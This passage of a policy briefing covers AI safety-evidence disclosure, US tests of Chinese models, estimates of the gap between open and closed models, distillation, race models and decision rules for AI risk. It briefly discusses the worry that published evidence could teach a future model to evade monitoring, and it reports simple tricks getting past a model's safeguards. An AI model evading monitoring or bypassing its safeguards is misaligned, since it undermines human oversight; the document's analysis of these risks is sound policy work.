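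Attackers could use published safety evidence too. A list of ways to switch off a company's monitoring would help an intruder or a disloyal employee. It could also end up in the training data of a future model, which might then be able to evade monitoring. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for leaving the details out.

IFP replies that publishing general technical figures would change little, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of them already. It accepts that some recent breakthroughs should stay secret. Anthropic evidently considers its own figures more sensitive, given how much it redacted from METR's November assessment. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence, but they can distinguish the details of training methods, which could save a rival years, from aggregate figures such as the share of AI agents' work that nobody monitors.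 That share is of great interest to a government and would save a rival almost no time.

The argument also applies much more strongly to publication than to confidential disclosure. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that these were reasons not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

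Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and few legislators could interpret raw training data without help. A leader's staff can get some of the benefit of the secret evidence without seeing it by asking the reviewer whether it made the risk look higher or lower and which conclusions depended on it. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR disclose whether its findings relied heavily on redacted information, and any government that commissions a review should insist that the reviewer be allowed to disclose at least that much.

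## Comparing national strategies

A government can test any model that a foreign company releases, even though it cannot order the company to hand over its documents. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so American officials can download them and run them on their own servers. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has published the results of several such tests since September 2025.

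### The American tests of Chinese models

CAISI first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model also did similar work to DeepSeek's for 35 percent less money on average. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI evaluated the Chinese models because a presidential plan required it to, so its methods deserve the same scrutiny as a company's.

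In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It scored 93 percent on one set of maths problems, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 40 percent on a set of hacking problems, where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

The May 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first in the series to measure the gap in time. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

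In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a four-month-old model, at hacking. CAISI did not compare costs this time.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. The assessment covered only hacking, so its results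 do not contradict the launch-day praise for K3's other abilities.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, and reported that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests described earlier.

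China's estimated lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the scores give little evidence that China was catching up. GLM-5.2 and V4 were within about two points of each other on all seven software, science and maths benchmarks in the July report, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only at hacking. A model at V4's level would have been ten months behind by June, not six. CAISI had meanwhile dropped an abstract reasoning test on which V4 did badly and added a new hacking test, so the change of benchmarks may explain much of the apparent gain.

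### Why V4 was two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Both can be accurate because they come from different tests.

V4 scored within seven points of GPT-5.5, the leading model in the comparison, on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. These six were mostly well-known public tests of maths and science, on which every good model now scores highly. Nearly all of the gap between the two models came from the other three benchmarks.

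| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles (partly private) | 79% | 46% |

CAISI has a good defence of its choice. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas a developer can leave out the tests its model does badly on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. And private tasks cannot have leaked into the training data.

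There are still reasonable objections to the estimated gap. V4's hacking score is an estimate from part of the test. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and only one of the nine benchmarks tested abstract reasoning, so a single set of puzzles had a large influence on the total. V4's 28-point margin of error doesn't account for these problems. The frontier moved by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, 28 points represents about two weeks of progress, while a different choice of tests can change the estimated gap by six months.

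CAISI gave every model the same number of tokens for a task, which is a fair way to compare skill. But V4's tokens are cheap, so someone with a fixed budget could let it work longer or try more often. Comparing the models at equal dollar cost would probably have shown a smaller gap.

### What the cost comparisons leave out

For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than that model, depending on the benchmark.

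With one reference model, the result depends heavily on how that model's prices happen to fit the task. For a million tokens, the developers charged:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has recently read | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading a million tokens of new documents and writing a 100,000-token report costs $2.09 with V4 and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. If an agent instead reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads ten million tokens of its earlier work, and writes 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.84 with V4 and $1.35 with GPT-5.4 mini. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task, even if both use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do.

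The selection rule also excludes a comparison many buyers want, between V4 and the best American model. A ministry that uses the American model will want to know how much it would save by switching and how much worse the work would be, but CAISI compared V4 only with a model of similar price and ability.

These are prices for running a model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 was the cost of the final training run, and the price of a V4 token doesn't show what V4 cost to develop. A company can sell tokens below cost to win customers, or charge well above cost because it has no close competitor. A leader who hears that Chinese AI is "cheaper" should ask whether that refers to developing it or using it.

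### Other estimates of the gap

Several other groups have estimated the lag, though most compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than comparing countries. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on its capabilities index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives much shorter lags. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used the same firm's scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and put the lag at about three months on 3 December 2026. Another post, *How far behind are open models?*, separated public benchmarks from private ones.

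| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro and American models, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | V4 Pro and closed models | 2.2 months |
| The same | GLM-5.2 and closed models | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, 2026 average | 4 months |
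| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | about 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American models | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag tend to be shorter when they rely on public tests than when they include private ones. Open-weight developers may be training harder for well-known tests, or their models may be weaker at the long, unfamiliar tasks common in private tests. In either case, a government that wants to use a model for new work should give the private results more weight.

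The lag of open-weight models also differs from the lag of Chinese models. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as China's Kimi. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the open-weight lag would grow even though China had not fallen further behind.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when they are made. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot released the model in late October and planned to publish the weights on 4 November. It beat GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September, on Artificial Analysis's main index. An estimate made on the day of release would have been at most two months. By 3 December, GPT-6 Astra was between two and three months old, so the lag had grown even though neither model had changed. Staff should record whether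 an estimate gives the lag at release or today.

Leaders also should not use the average trend to convert a gap in points into a lag in months. The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index corresponded to a gap of 8 points, which would be seven months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. The two lags differ because the frontier moves in jumps and moved faster than average in 2026. For example, if a closed model scores 8 points above every other model in August and none matches it by December, its closest follower is 8 points and four months behind.

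Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models can mislead. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's figure comes from a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and the votes are turned into ratings like those used in chess. The best models score about 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means people preferred the American model about 56 percent of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often people preferred each model.

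### How distillation helps a follower

These lags are short given how much more American companies spend. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with a tenth of the compute could keep up by inventing better methods faster, copying the leader's methods, or distillation. Epoch AI doubts that the first two favour the follower much, since rich companies also have good researchers and can copy in return. Distillation favours the follower because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from.

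A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers can pay experts for fewer worked solutions and use less compute having its own model find good ones by trial and error. It doesn't need many answers. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At $10 per million tokens, those amounts would cost $40,000 and $1 million. Pre-training a large model can cost a hundred times as much.

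The follower still has to pay for that pre-training, and a small model can hold only part of the knowledge in a large one. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Reasoning generally also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower has to build systems for it.

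In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. Earlier, a tenfold increase in compute added roughly 8 to 15 points on its index. If distillation cuts a tenfold compute disadvantage to about threefold, the expected gap falls to 4 to 8 points. The actual gap of 8 points fits both ranges, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

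The American and Chinese governments disagree sharply about distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In November Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

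Kimi K3's poor hacking results may be a sign that it learned from American models' answers, as The Decoder suggested in a headline. American companies block many hacking requests, so those answers would have included few examples of hacking. But the weakness did not last long. If Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Mythos 5 three months later, Moonshot must have found another way to teach hacking or a way around the blocks.

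A better test is now under way. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. If American companies cut off access to their models and the lag grows within a model generation or two, distillation was probably important. But if chip supplies tighten at the same time, nobody will be able to separate the two effects.

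### Countries want different things

A country's lag in months behind the leading model measures its success only if it is trying to have the best model. That is mostly the goal in the United States, where companies spend far more on frontier models than those of any other country and the government judges the country's progress against China's best models.

China puts more weight on getting its models used. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy of cheap, open-weight models that the government can promote abroad. Beijing has centralised decisions about where to build data centres and is linking them so that companies can rent idle machines. It steers heavy computing work to western provinces, where energy is easier to get. A foreign ministry programme offers models and training to developing countries. Osaji puts the price of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model,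 at about $1.71 per million tokens, 85 percent less than GPT-5.5 at $11.25. If Kimi needs three times as many tokens for the same job, the saving drops to 54 percent, and the buyer still gets a weaker model, though it is good enough for many uses.

Osaji reports that Alibaba's Qwen models were the most widely adopted open-weight models in the world by October 2025. But a low price doesn't guarantee users. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads a month after its release as OpenAI's open-weight model had at the same point. Having users doesn't guarantee much revenue either. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, compared with about $4.5 billion for Anthropic.

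It is hard to know how much of this is strategy and how much is due to a shortage of chips. A company that cannot match its rivals' training runs has a strong reason to compete on price. Moonshot still seems to be trying to build frontier models, since its latest have about 3 trillion parameters. China might well spend more on frontier models if it could buy the chips.

The European Union is paying for shared computing sites and requiring foreign developers to follow its rules in exchange for access to its market. The strategy's success depends on whether companies comply and whether European firms use the sites.

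The Gulf states have money and energy. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. A site of that size costs about $38 billion, by the estimate given earlier. The data centre would give the Emirates income and influence without a leading model of their own, but exporting the chips requires American licences, so the United States keeps some control over the supply.

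Smaller countries can choose a narrower goal. In September 2025 Swiss universities and their national computing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model designed to be transparent and multilingual. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $10 million for the final run at $2 per chip-hour. Singapore's national AI programme saved more money by building a model for South-East Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen. Britain has invested in testing other countries' models, and its AI Security Institute can influence developers that Britain could not afford to compete with.

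### How a ranking can change its winner

Composite indexes are meant to combine such different aims in one score. They convert each indicator to a common scale, usually 0 to 100, then take a weighted average. The choice of conversion method and weights can determine which country ranks first.

Suppose country A invests $100 billion a year in AI and scores 40 for adoption, while country B invests $10 billion and scores 75. The index scores investment on a logarithmic scale, where $1 billion scores 0 and each tenfold increase adds 50 points, so A scores 100 for investment and B scores 50.

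| Weight on investment | Weight on adoption | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 76 | 60 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 62.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 64 | 65 |
| 20% | 80% | 52 | 70 |

B overtakes A when the weight on investment falls below about 41 percent. The ranking depends just as much on the scale used to score investment. If points were proportional to dollars invested, with $100 billion still scoring 100, B would get only 10 points for investment. With a 40 percent weight on investment, A would then win by 64 to 49 instead of losing by one point.

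Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets users rank countries by their own preferences. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) describes a version that compared up to 26 countries on 22 indicators. The report also found that China had overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal articles, while American papers at AI conferences still received more citations. Which of the two ranks ahead in research therefore depends on how heavily the user weights journals relative to conferences.

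Adjustable weights are more transparent than a fixed ranking, but they also let an official choose weights that produce a convenient answer. A briefing should therefore give the range of weights over which the result holds. In the example, A leads when investment counts for more than 41 percent. The briefing should also show the separate scores, because a leader who wants more hospitals to use AI can act on an adoption score of 40 but not on a total of 64.

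### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) argued in *Racing to the Precipice* that this kind of measurement could be dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

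Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster, while at e = 0 it does not mind who wins.

Take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It stays back as long as the second payoff is at least as large, which means that s is no more than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses

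s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity, the risk of disaster is 20 percent at a lead of 0.8, 50 percent at a lead of 0.5, and 90 percent at a lead of 0.1. If enmity halves, the risk falls to zero at a lead of 0.5.

If each team knows only its own ability, its best choice with two teams is s = c ÷ (1 + e). If nobody knows any ability, including their own, both choose s = μ ÷ (2e), again up to 1. Averaging over all possible abilities gives these risks of disaster:

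| | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, which is the paper's best-known result. This result has little practical use, because developers test their own models and cannot avoid learning roughly how good they are. A government therefore chooses between the last two columns, and which is safer varies. Openness increases the danger when ability matters more than risk-taking (a high μ) and the rivals are bitter enemies, but can reduce it when they are less hostile. More teams or more enmity generally raise the danger.

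Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) examined the question more generally in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model allows the team with the better performance to lose sometimes. How often it wins depends on how "decisive" the race is. One common way to write this is

chance of winning = xᵈ ÷ (xᵈ + yᵈ)

where x and y are the two sides' performance and d is decisiveness. A 10 percent advantage wins 52 percent of the time if d is 1, and 87 percent of the time if d is 20. Races with high decisiveness are usually more dangerous, since a small cut in safety buys a large gain in the chance of winning.

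Some research has found that information about a rival has two opposite effects. If it shows that the rivals are far apart, the follower may stop trying to win, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they are close, both have more reason to take safety risks. Whether openness helps on balance depends on how decisive the race is and how likely the two sides are to discover that they are close.

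Both models assume that the information is correct. Estimates of V4's lag ranged from two to eight months. A leader who believed the two-month estimate would see a close race and might approve risks that an eight-month lag would not justify. Developers that are behind have a commercial reason to understate the gap, and companies that want government support have a reason to make the rival look close. A careful independent estimate can make a race safer if the true gap is larger than people think, and more dangerous if it is smaller.

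The models also rest on the assumption that everyone has the same goal. If China mainly wants its AI models to be widely used, it can do well without finishing first, which lowers both enmity and decisiveness. American officials who treat every Chinese release as an attempt to take the lead could start the kind of race they fear. But China's strategy could change if it got enough chips, or if it decided that the first country with much more powerful AI would keep its lead permanently.

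Information could help most when the rivals have an agreement, which neither basic model includes. Two governments that promise to test their AI systems before release each need a way to check that the other is doing so. They can share evidence about safeguards and accidents without revealing how capable their best systems are, so each learns whether the other is being careful without learning how close the race is.

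## Turning the figures into a decision

Whatever a country hopes to gain from AI, its leader eventually has to approve or refuse particular projects. The simplest way to do this with numbers is to weigh the expected gain against the expected loss. Suppose a project costs C and brings a benefit B if all goes well, but has a probability p of a disaster that causes a loss L. It is worth doing if

(1 − p) × B > C + p × L

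Rearranging this gives the probability of disaster at which the project only just breaks even:

break-even risk = (B − C) ÷ (B + L)

Suppose a new generation of models costs $50 billion, would bring $500 billion in benefits, and could cause a disaster costing $50 trillion (these numbers are invented). The break-even risk of disaster is 450 ÷ 50,500, or about 0.9 percent.

| Change to the invented example | Break-even risk |
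|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Cost doubles to $100 billion | 0.8% |
| Benefit rises to $5 trillion | 9% |
| Loss falls to $5 trillion | 8% |
| Loss rises to $500 trillion | 0.09% |

Cost data give a usable value for C, but even doubling C hardly changes the answer. Performance data give only a rough idea of B, since the growth forecasts described earlier differ by a factor of up to 50. Neither kind of data gives p or L. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a loss of $50 trillion is equivalent to 5 million deaths. If everyone in the United States died, the loss would be about $3.4 quadrillion, and the break-even risk would fall to about 0.013 percent.

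All four numbers should measure the difference the decision makes. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent with the project and 1.5 percent without it, because a rival is building something similar, then p is 0.5 percent. The rival's model might also supply some of the benefit, which would make B smaller.

### How much risk is extra income worth?

The rule values every dollar equally, which makes little sense when the gain is great wealth and the loss is everyone's life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so using the AI is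 worthwhile at first.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1 percent risk then cancels out the 10 percent gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

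| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the AI is not worth using at all, whichever γ applies. Jones described both risk figures as "completely made up".

In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk is about 30 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

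Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the life expectancy of people alive today. If superintelligence would extend their remaining lives from 40 years to 1,400, launching it raises their life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he saw in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At the other extreme, if future generations count almost as much as people today and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk in Jones's model falls towards zero.

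The answers range from almost 0 to 97 percent even when there is no disagreement about how capable or dangerous AI is. A leader's staff cannot settle the question with better data, but they can show which value judgement leads to which answer.

A government can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For most of the values Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions were mostly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The weakest input is how much each dollar reduces the risk, because nobody has measured it.

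### When it pays to go slowly

The rule also treats the decision as a single yes or no. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

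Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, the chance is

0.2 × e^(−t/20) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−t/20) + 0.8)

which is about 13 percent after 10 years and 3 percent after 40. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

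If a technology's potential damage would exceed what it produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The potential damage also grows faster, and the long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay sacrifices little in comparison. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that society learns about the danger just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans assumed instead that people discover harms only by using AI. In that case, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can later reverse the adoption. Each assumption can be right for different risks. Testers can learn a lot about hacking before a model's release, but learning how AI tutors affect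 a generation of pupils requires using the tutors in schools.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allowed for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator caps how far a developer can scale up in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. The developer may go slower, for instance if it has privately found a danger. They proved that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the developer knows and however much it stands to gain. However, the model has only one developer and one regulator, so it leaves out foreign rivals who ignore the limit.

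### Deciding without a probability

Nobody can give a defensible value of p for most of the risks that worry leaders. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) warned that searching for predictions can be counterproductive in a fast-changing world. RDM tests each strategy against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. The OECD's scenarios for AI to 2030 suit this approach. They range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and the OECD gives none of them a probability (*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, 2026).

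*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) described three camps in American security policy. Sceptics expect AI as capable as people to be decades away, if it comes at all, so they would avoid overbuilding and spend on ships and missiles. Marathoners expect gradual change, one industry after another, so they would concentrate on getting AI used, with smaller data centres near the people who need them. Sprinters think that human-level AI is close and that the first country to build it will probably stay ahead permanently. They would put everything into training, even if it meant scrapping a new fighter aircraft.

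This table gives invented net benefits, in billions of dollars, for each strategy in each future.

| Strategy | AI stalls | AI spreads gradually | Rapid breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Marathoner | −50 | 400 | 800 |
| Sprinter | −300 | 200 | 1,000 |

One way to choose is to pick the strategy that, at worst, falls least short of the best choice for the future that arrives. The largest shortfall is $800 billion for the sceptic, $300 billion for the sprinter and $200 billion for the marathoner, so the marathoner's strategy is safest. But if winning the sprint were worth $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the marathoner could fall short by $1.2 trillion, and sprinting would be safest.

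Staff can also work out which probability would change the choice. If the two slower futures are equally likely, sprinting beats the marathon on average only when the chance of a breakthrough is above 53 percent. With the $2 trillion prize, the threshold falls to 16 percent. The argument is then about whether being first brings a lasting advantage. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants' views on that question affected how seriously they considered responses that would speed up American AI but could make a crisis more dangerous.

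In August 2025, Webster recommended the marathon for the time being, partly because human-level AI seemed unlikely in the near term. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have since estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. These leaders have an interest in the claim, but together with the faster progress measured at Anthropic, it is a reason to review the choice more than once a year.

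The method has its own weakness, because whoever lists the futures can influence the result. A list with five disasters and one success will favour caution. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) used arguments from decision theory and voting theory to examine whether choosing strategies that do well enough across many futures is a sound rule. A leader should at least ask people from all three camps to add futures to the list.

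Some measures are useful in every column of the table. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Repairing hospital networks, for example, is worthwhile even if AI never improves again.

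Better information can be worth far more than it costs. Suppose that in the first example, staff think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3 percent. The average is above the break-even level, so the leader should refuse the project. If research showed that the risk was 0.1 percent, the leader could go ahead and expect to gain about $400 billion. There is a one-half chance of that result, so knowing the answer is worth about $200 billion. A research programme with a 1 percent chance of finding the answer would therefore be worth about $2 billion. For comparison, IFP's proposed budget for CAISI is $84 million a year. But if staff thought the risk was either 3 or 5 percent, knowing which would be worth nothing, because the leader should refuse either way.

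Leaders who wait for evidence should decide beforehand what evidence would make them act. IFP suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what to do if it passes a certain threshold. A usable rule specifies the test, who runs it, how large a change must be to rule out chance, and what the government will do. In August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster progress while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up, so a rule that referred only to "a marked acceleration" would have left people arguing about whether one had occurred. Compute thresholds can also trigger action, although they miss models trained with more efficient methods.

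### A public compute subsidy

Suppose a government is considering spending $3.3 billion a year on computing for AI. According to Webster's figures, the US government spent that much on all AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private investment was $109 billion in 2024. A subsidy this small hardly changes the chance of a disaster, so the government only has to judge whether the benefit exceeds the cost.

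The data are most useful for deciding who should get the subsidy. Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on compute, so the whole subsidy would increase that by about 8 percent. If ten times the compute adds 8 to 15 points on the capabilities index, 8 percent more adds 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is too little to measure. The same money could raise the compute budgets of more than 360 research groups from $1 million to $10 million each.

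Researchers may not need more compute. Lohn cited a survey in which the vast majority of AI researchers were not building the general-purpose models that require extreme scale. People developing translation for languages with little written text are often short of data, and more chips would not help them. Applicants should therefore have to show that a lack of compute is limiting their work.

Staff cannot estimate from the data what the groups would discover, or how many would have found the compute elsewhere. If half would have, the subsidy achieves half as much. Demand is also hard to predict, because a public centre would mostly run open-weight models and the Center for a New American Security (2026) sees significant uncertainty about how the market will divide between those and closed models.

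Building in stages limits the damage from a wrong guess. The government could spend $1 billion in the first year and release the rest only if approved projects kept the machines busy. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the remaining $2.3 billion would buy as much computing a year later as $3.4 billion buys today. A sceptic could accept this plan because the government can stop after the first stage, and a marathoner could accept it because it gives more people access to computing. A sprinter would want a subsidy at least ten times as large, and would have to defend the belief that being first is decisive.

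### A pause on larger training runs

Suppose the proposal is to forbid any training run larger than today's biggest for one year. Leaders can estimate the resulting delay from the data. Models would still improve, because developers could go on experimenting and finding better algorithms. The calculation used earlier gives about 12 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so if algorithms improve threefold a year, they would add 12 × log₁₀(3), or about 6 points, compared with the usual yearly gain of 14. The best models would end the year about seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay would range from five months with faster algorithmic progress to nine months with slower progress.

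Performance data also show what a country risks by pausing alone. If its models gain 6 points a year while a rival's gain 14, a lead of 8 points disappears in a year. The rival might also slow down if it relies on distilling the leader's models.

Staff cannot work out from cost and performance data whether the seven months are worth having. They also need to know the starting risk of disaster and how fast safety research reduces it, and nobody knows either. Suppose the delay costs $500 billion in lost benefits and a disaster would again cost $50 trillion. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. If safety research reduces the risk by 20 percent a year, seven months reduce it by about 12 percent, so the risk has to start above about 8 percent. If safety research halves the risk each year, a starting risk of about 3 percent is enough.

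Bostrom's timing model depends on the same two unknowns. When the starting risk was low, launching at once was usually best. Otherwise, the best delay was typically less than ten years. Bostrom also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For instance, if companies kept buying chips during a year-long pause, they could start much larger runs as soon as it ended. A speed limit of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed would reduce that jump. If the largest run could double each year, the same calculation gives a gain of about 9 points a year.

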